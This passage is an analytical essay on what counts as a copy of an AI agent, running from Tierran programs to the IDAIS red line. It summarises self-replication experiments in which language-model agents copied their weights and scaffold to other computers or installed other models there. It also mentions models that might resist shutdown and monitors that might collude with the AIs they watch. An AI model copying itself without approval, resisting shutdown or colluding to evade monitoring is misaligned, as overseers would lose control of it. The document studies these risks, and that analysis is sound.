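These cases suggest that leaving out a piece of state is harmless if the offspring can recover it, or do without it, and still continue the line. To continue the line, the offspring must produce offspring that can do the same. Recovery has to work in the offspring's actual surroundings and finish while the offspring is still alive.

This requirement is weaker than the snapshot criterion, which requires a copy to do exactly what the original would have done next. Cotler and colleagues use a similarly lenient condition, because a copy need not be at the same point in its sequence of patterns as its parent.

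If the self-printing counter has reached 7, a copy of its text alone doesn't preserve that number. The copy doesn't need the number to print its text, so every later printout will work as well as the first. However, a user who wanted the count would lose it.

A Tierran program's daughter can do without its mother's stack, and it can recover its own address and size if it starts early enough to measure them, so leaving these out is then harmless. If its registers are zero and its mother starts it just after the measuring step, it will request a block of size zero, which Tierra refuses, so it will never have offspring. With its mother's registers, it could at least make copies of its mother. The daughter can neither recover the instruction pointer nor do without it, so Tierra has to supply one.

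A program can leave out part of its code if its surroundings supply it. Some Tierran programs lost their copying instructions through evolution and run a neighbour's instead. Ray called these programs parasites, and they can't reproduce unless a neighbour with the instructions is nearby.

Suppose an offspring of Chang and Lipson's first network gets the code and the fixed random numbers, but new random weights. It will report its weights as poorly as its parent did before training, so it can't pass them on that way. If a training program is available, the offspring can learn to report its weights without outside data, because the correct answers are the weights themselves. The network that also reads digits needs the 60,000 training images too. In both cases, training produces new weights that give the network a similar ability, but it doesn't recover the parent's weights.

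Whether that counts as recovery depends on what is supposed to continue. Retraining continues a line of networks that can report their own weights, but a line defined by these particular weights ended when they were left out. Similarly, a toadflax seed that loses the marks on that one gene grows into a healthy plant with ordinary flowers and has offspring. The toadflax line continues, but the line of symmetrical flowers ends.

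## What counts as a copy of an AI system

People can copy some parts of an AI agent and leave out others, so what counts as a copy again depends on what is supposed to continue. For example, an agent that buys office supplies handles a request for chairs as follows.

1. The scaffold assembles a text from the prompt (instructions that the company wrote in advance), notes from the agent's stored memory, and the conversation so far. This text is the current context.
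2. The scaffold sends the context to a server that runs the language model.
3. Using its weights, the model turns the context into a large number of intermediate values, called activations, and from these it computes the next piece of text. That may be a reply or a command, such as a request for a price list.
4. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the context and goes back to step 2.

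A copy of the agent might include any of six parts.

| Part | In the office agent | Which layer it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file of several billion numbers | Program text, and also machinery |
| Scaffold | A folder of Python files | Program text |
| Prompt | Instructions to buy supplies and be polite to suppliers | Program text |
| Stored memory | A note that orders above $500 need the manager's approval | Running state, saved to disk |
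| Current context | The prompt, the notes in use and today's messages about chairs | Running state |
| Activations | The values computed from that context | Running state |

The processors and the software that runs the model are machinery too, and none of the six parts includes them.

The weights belong to two layers because they are data for the server but also interpret the prompt. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) makes this distinction for agents that can modify themselves. Editing an agent's description of itself changes an instruction, whereas editing its weights "alters the interpreter of the instruction". The Python interpreter also belongs to two layers.

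Stored memory is also hard to classify. The agent writes its notes while it works, so they are running state, but they are already on disk when the next run begins, like program text. They resemble the count that a programmer writes into the counter as `n = 7`.

Activations are the easiest part to leave out, because a server with the same weights and context can compute them again. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a post on an online forum, notes that hardware doesn't always repeat such calculations exactly, so the result may differ very slightly. Many agents also choose their words partly at random, so even a copy with all six parts will soon diverge from the original unless both get the same random numbers.

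### The red line on copying

At an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers agreed on red lines, or things that AI systems should never do. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. Under the first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This covers both "exact copies" and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities".

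The wording doesn't specify which parts an exact copy must contain. If the weights are enough, an agent that backs up its own model file has made an exact copy. If the copy must also include the context, an agent could start its model on a thousand computers without making any exact copies. The clause about similar abilities would probably cover that case, but it includes no method for comparing abilities. If an agent installs a compressed version of its model, with every weight rounded to save space, the copy is not exact, and whether its abilities are similar depends on the test.

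Some ordinary uses of agents are also hard to classify. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 subagents on a complex task. When an agent starts subagents that run on the same model, each gets its own context, but nobody needs to copy the weights. Someone who identifies the AI with its weights will say that the agent has not copied itself, while someone who identifies it with a single conversation may say that the agent has produced as many as a hundred new AIs. The second person will then want to know whether the user who requested the work approved of them.

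The requirement of "approval and assistance" is also unclear. Read literally, it forbids an agent from copying itself without help, even if it has permission. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, a phrase that refers only to permission.

A general warning can leave these points open, but researchers have to settle them to decide which test results show that a system has crossed the line.

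### A running, separate copy

For the experiments in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) defined self-replication as an AI system creating, without human help, "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality on a device it can access.

These conditions exclude files that the system has merely saved to another disk, because they aren't running. They also exclude a copy that stops working when the original stops, because it isn't separate, and some other freely available model that an agent installs, because it doesn't have the same functionality. Earlier tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind included such installations. Pan and colleagues consider them a lesser task because the installed model could not copy itself again, as a copy of the whole system could.

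The definition combines several of the views already described. The system has to copy its text, start the software part of the machinery, and preserve the function. It doesn't have to preserve its running state or build a computer.

The requirement that a copy be separate from the original is also why Pan and colleagues chose mainly open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company such as OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models on its own servers, and an agent built on one of them sends its context there and gets text back. Such an agent can copy its scaffold and prompt to a new computer, but the new agent will query the same server as the old one, and both will stop if OpenAI switches that server off.

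Every replicator depends on some environment. Pan and colleagues' copies, for example, needed electricity and a graphics processor that somebody else supplied. But there is a good reason to treat a remote model differently from electricity, which is the same for every agent. The model does nearly all of the agent's interpreting and deciding, so a copy without it lacks the part that most distinguishes this agent from others.

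Pan and colleagues put 32 language models into the same scaffold and gave each of the resulting systems ten attempts. They asked each system to replicate itself on another simulated computer but didn't tell it the steps. An attempt succeeded if the model server and the agent program were both running there at the end and the agent answered a greeting. As of March 2025, 11 of the 32 systems had succeeded at least once, and the two best had each succeeded in seven of their ten attempts. The models dated from May 2024 to January 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how many of today's systems could do the same.

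Replying to a greeting is a weak test of "the same functionality", because a system could pass it and still fail at everything else, including copying itself. But if the weights and code are exact copies, the new system very probably has the original's abilities.

The success criterion doesn't require the copy to have any of the original's memory or context, so a text copy is enough. One file that the system had to transfer contains the code for its memory module, which collects the conversation in a list and drops the oldest messages when the list gets too long. The file doesn't contain the messages themselves, so a new process starts with an empty list unless the agent also passes on the contents.

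Leaving the context out of the copy probably helped. At the moment of copying, the original's context consisted mostly of the instruction to replicate and a record of half-finished steps. A copy that inherited this context might have continued replicating, as a Tierran daughter would if it started in the middle of its mother's copying loop.

The IDAIS wording can also be read in two ways. If the red line concerns abilities, the 11 systems had crossed it, because they could copy themselves without assistance. But the researchers had asked for the copies, so these attempts did not cross the line if it concerns what systems do without permission.

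Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues instead tested the parts of self-replication separately. Their benchmark, RepliBench, covers obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, starting a replica on new computers and keeping it running there for a long time. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Requiring the replica to keep running for a long time is stricter than Pan and colleagues' test, in which the copy only has to last long enough to answer a greeting. It is also closer to what matters for a replicator, which has to survive until it can produce offspring.

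### Copies that depend on another model

In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, warned that small AI models might be able to replicate on cheap household devices within months. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises their experiments and the objections. In one experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed a copying cycle across eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. But the devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so that model ran on a separate server.

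Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication. By Pan and colleagues' definition, he is right about this experiment, because the copies relied on a server that nobody had copied. Zhou and Freeman had already stated this limit. They warn about the time when a model that fits on such a device can also direct the copying. They roughly estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate.

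Another study raises the question of how to describe an AI copying a different AI. The Romanian news channel Antena 3 reported on tests that Palisade Research published in May 2026. In those tests, Qwen models copied themselves to other computers, while GPT and Claude models, whose weights are not public, installed Qwen there instead.

If a copy must have the same weights as the original, a Claude model that installs Qwen has not replicated itself. However, Pan and colleagues' reason for discounting such installations doesn't quite apply. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the agents copied prompts and scaffolds along with weights, and the new copies could continue the process. In von Neumann's terms, the Claude model is then a constructor that builds a different kind of replicator. From the next generation on, Qwen copies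 itself, so the line contains no more Claude models.

People who identify the agent with its scaffold and prompt can reply that the agent did copy itself and changed its model in the process, just as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent changed models when researchers gave it a newer one. This position is consistent, but it treats the model as a replaceable component, even though the agent relies on the model for most of what it does. It is more accurate to say that Claude started a line of replicators but is not part of it. The red line might not cover this first step, because a smaller Qwen model is not an exact copy of Claude and is not clearly similar in ability. Anyone worried about uncontrolled copying would still want a rule against that step.

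### One agent, restarted without its memory

Suppose that on Monday the office agent is about to order a desk for $700. It finds the note about the $500 limit in its stored memory and asks the manager first. On Tuesday the disk fails. The company restarts the agent on Wednesday with the same weights, scaffold and prompt, but the notes and conversations are gone. The agent then orders chairs for $900 without asking anyone.

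The forum post on senses of sameness distinguishes several methods for deciding whether two actions belong to the same AI. These methods give different answers when applied to the two orders.

| What the two actions must share | Monday's and Wednesday's orders |
|---|---|
| An original training run, whatever further training followed | Same AI |
| Exactly the same weights | Same AI |
| Context | They share only the prompt |
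| Activations | At most those for the prompt, if the server computes the same values again |
| A store of memories | Different AIs |
| Rewards during training | Doesn't apply, since nobody is training the agent |
| A role in training, such as writing code or criticising it | Same AI, because both orders belong to the same kind of task |

The senses can also conflict when nothing has gone wrong. In one of the post's examples, two AIs debate and a third judges them. All three may have the same original training, but the two debaters have similar prompts and the judge earns its rewards differently, so one can count one AI, two or three.

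The post is meant to help people think about whether AIs might collude. If one model monitors another and both come from the same training run, they may have the same faults and find it easier to coordinate, so shared weights matter even if the two have no memories in common. Memory matters more than weights for the office agent's spending limit.

*The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI systems understand themselves, discusses what an AI's "self" could include. A related post, *Persona self-replication experiment*, lists five of the paper's options: the instance, the weights, the persona, the lineage and the scaffolded system.

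- An instance is one conversation or run, so Wednesday's agent is a new one.
- By the weights, it is the same self as on Monday, and also the same as every other customer's agent that runs on this model.
- A persona is the character that the model plays. If the weights and prompt are enough to bring up the same polite buyer, the persona has survived, but a persona that had developed through months of notes might not.
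- A lineage is a line of successive models. Wednesday's agent belongs to the same one, and so would an agent with next year's version.
- The scaffolded system has survived if the notes were only something it used, and has changed if they were part of it.

Each option also implies a different kind of self-replication. If the self is the weights, replication means running them on more computers. A persona can spread without anyone copying the weights. In 2025, some personas persuaded users to share the prompts that produced them, and other users ran those prompts on the same model. Pasting such a conversation into a different model usually doesn't reproduce the character well, so a persona, like other texts, depends on the machinery that processes it. The post gives only a question mark for how an instance replicates. Copying a snapshot seems to fit, since two computers can then continue the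 same conversation from the same point.

The four views on the counter also disagree about the restarted agent. It fails the snapshot criterion because Monday's agent would have asked before buying the chairs. If copying the text is enough, the agent is a full copy, as long as stored notes don't count as text. People who require new machinery will say that the company restarted the agent and that the agent reproduced nothing. If only the function has to continue, the answer depends on whether the agent's job was to buy chairs or to buy chairs within the limit.

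An experiment by Tallam gives some idea of how much of an agent's behaviour its memory can carry. Tallam gave an agent a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The agent worked under the new description for a while and stored notes about users who wanted speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the notes. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five difficult tasks. The score was 2.0 at first, 7.0 under the decisive description with the notes, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

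```
(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68
```

The weights were the same throughout. Five tasks is a small sample, and some of the remaining change may only be the agent giving its users what they had asked for. But the office agent's lost note served that same purpose, so the experiment still supports the view that two agents with the same weights and prompt can behave quite differently because of their notes.

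### Counting AIs and holding someone responsible

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, point out that courts will have to choose among such answers, because when an AI causes harm, someone has to establish which AI did it. They list copying as one reason this is hard, since a copy may contain only the weights, the weights and the prompt, or the entire conversation as well. In their opening example, an agent starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. Counting by weights gives one AI, while counting by conversations gives eighteen. If some of the copies share a store of notes, counting by memory gives a number in between.

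Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes of identifying an AI. Thin identification links an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identification picks out the AI agent itself, as something with stable, coherent goals of its own.

Thin identification is easy in the case of the $900 chairs because the same company ran the agent on both days, so nobody has to decide whether it was the same agent. The details of the copy still matter for judging the company's conduct. The company restarted the purchasing agent without the note that limited its spending, and a court could ask whether a careful company would have kept a backup or put the limit in the prompt.

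Thick identification is harder. Suppose a regulator could ban the agent from making purchases. If the ban applies to the weights, it also stops thousands of other customers' agents from buying anything, even though they never overspent. If it applies to whatever has the agent's memory, the company can end the ban by deleting the notes and restarting. If it applies to the conversation, it ends when the conversation ends.

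Arbel and colleagues propose using agents' goals to decide whether to treat them as one agent or several. In their example, Anna gets the blame whenever her twin sister Betty does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one deters neither, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Copies of an AI could be like either pair. Having the same weights doesn't make them a single agent, because each may want to complete its own task and be indifferent to the other's.

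The same uncertainty affects measures that AI companies and governments have already taken. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because a model that expects to be lost might resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues note that this promise can reassure an AI only if what Anthropic preserves shares that AI's goals. If the goals belong to a single conversation, keeping the weights doesn't reassure it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control, but it doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when millions of instances are running.

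Since nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably from its weights or behaviour, Arbel and colleagues suggest a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. People would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold money, make contracts, sue and be sued, and an action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. The owners' names would be public, which solves the problem of thin identification.

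For thick identification, the proposal relies on incentives. An AI that manages an A-corp needs the A-corp's money and computers to pursue any goal, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs that share its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will lose their money and disappear. Over time, each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent with one set of goals, however many copies it contains.

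This would avoid much of the argument about copies, but the first step assumes that an AI manager can identify another AI's goals. Arbel and colleagues themselves say that people can't do this reliably, because two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. If AI managers are no better at it, the proposal depends on bad A-corps failing, and they could do a lot of harm first.

If an A-corp had bought the chairs, Wednesday's agent would have acted for it as long as it held the certificate, with or without Monday's notes. Any fine would come out of the same account. But a fine influences an agent only if the agent learns of it, and another restart without memory would erase that knowledge. The A-corp would have to keep a record of the fine outside the agent's memory, and the prompt would have to include an instruction for each new copy to read it.
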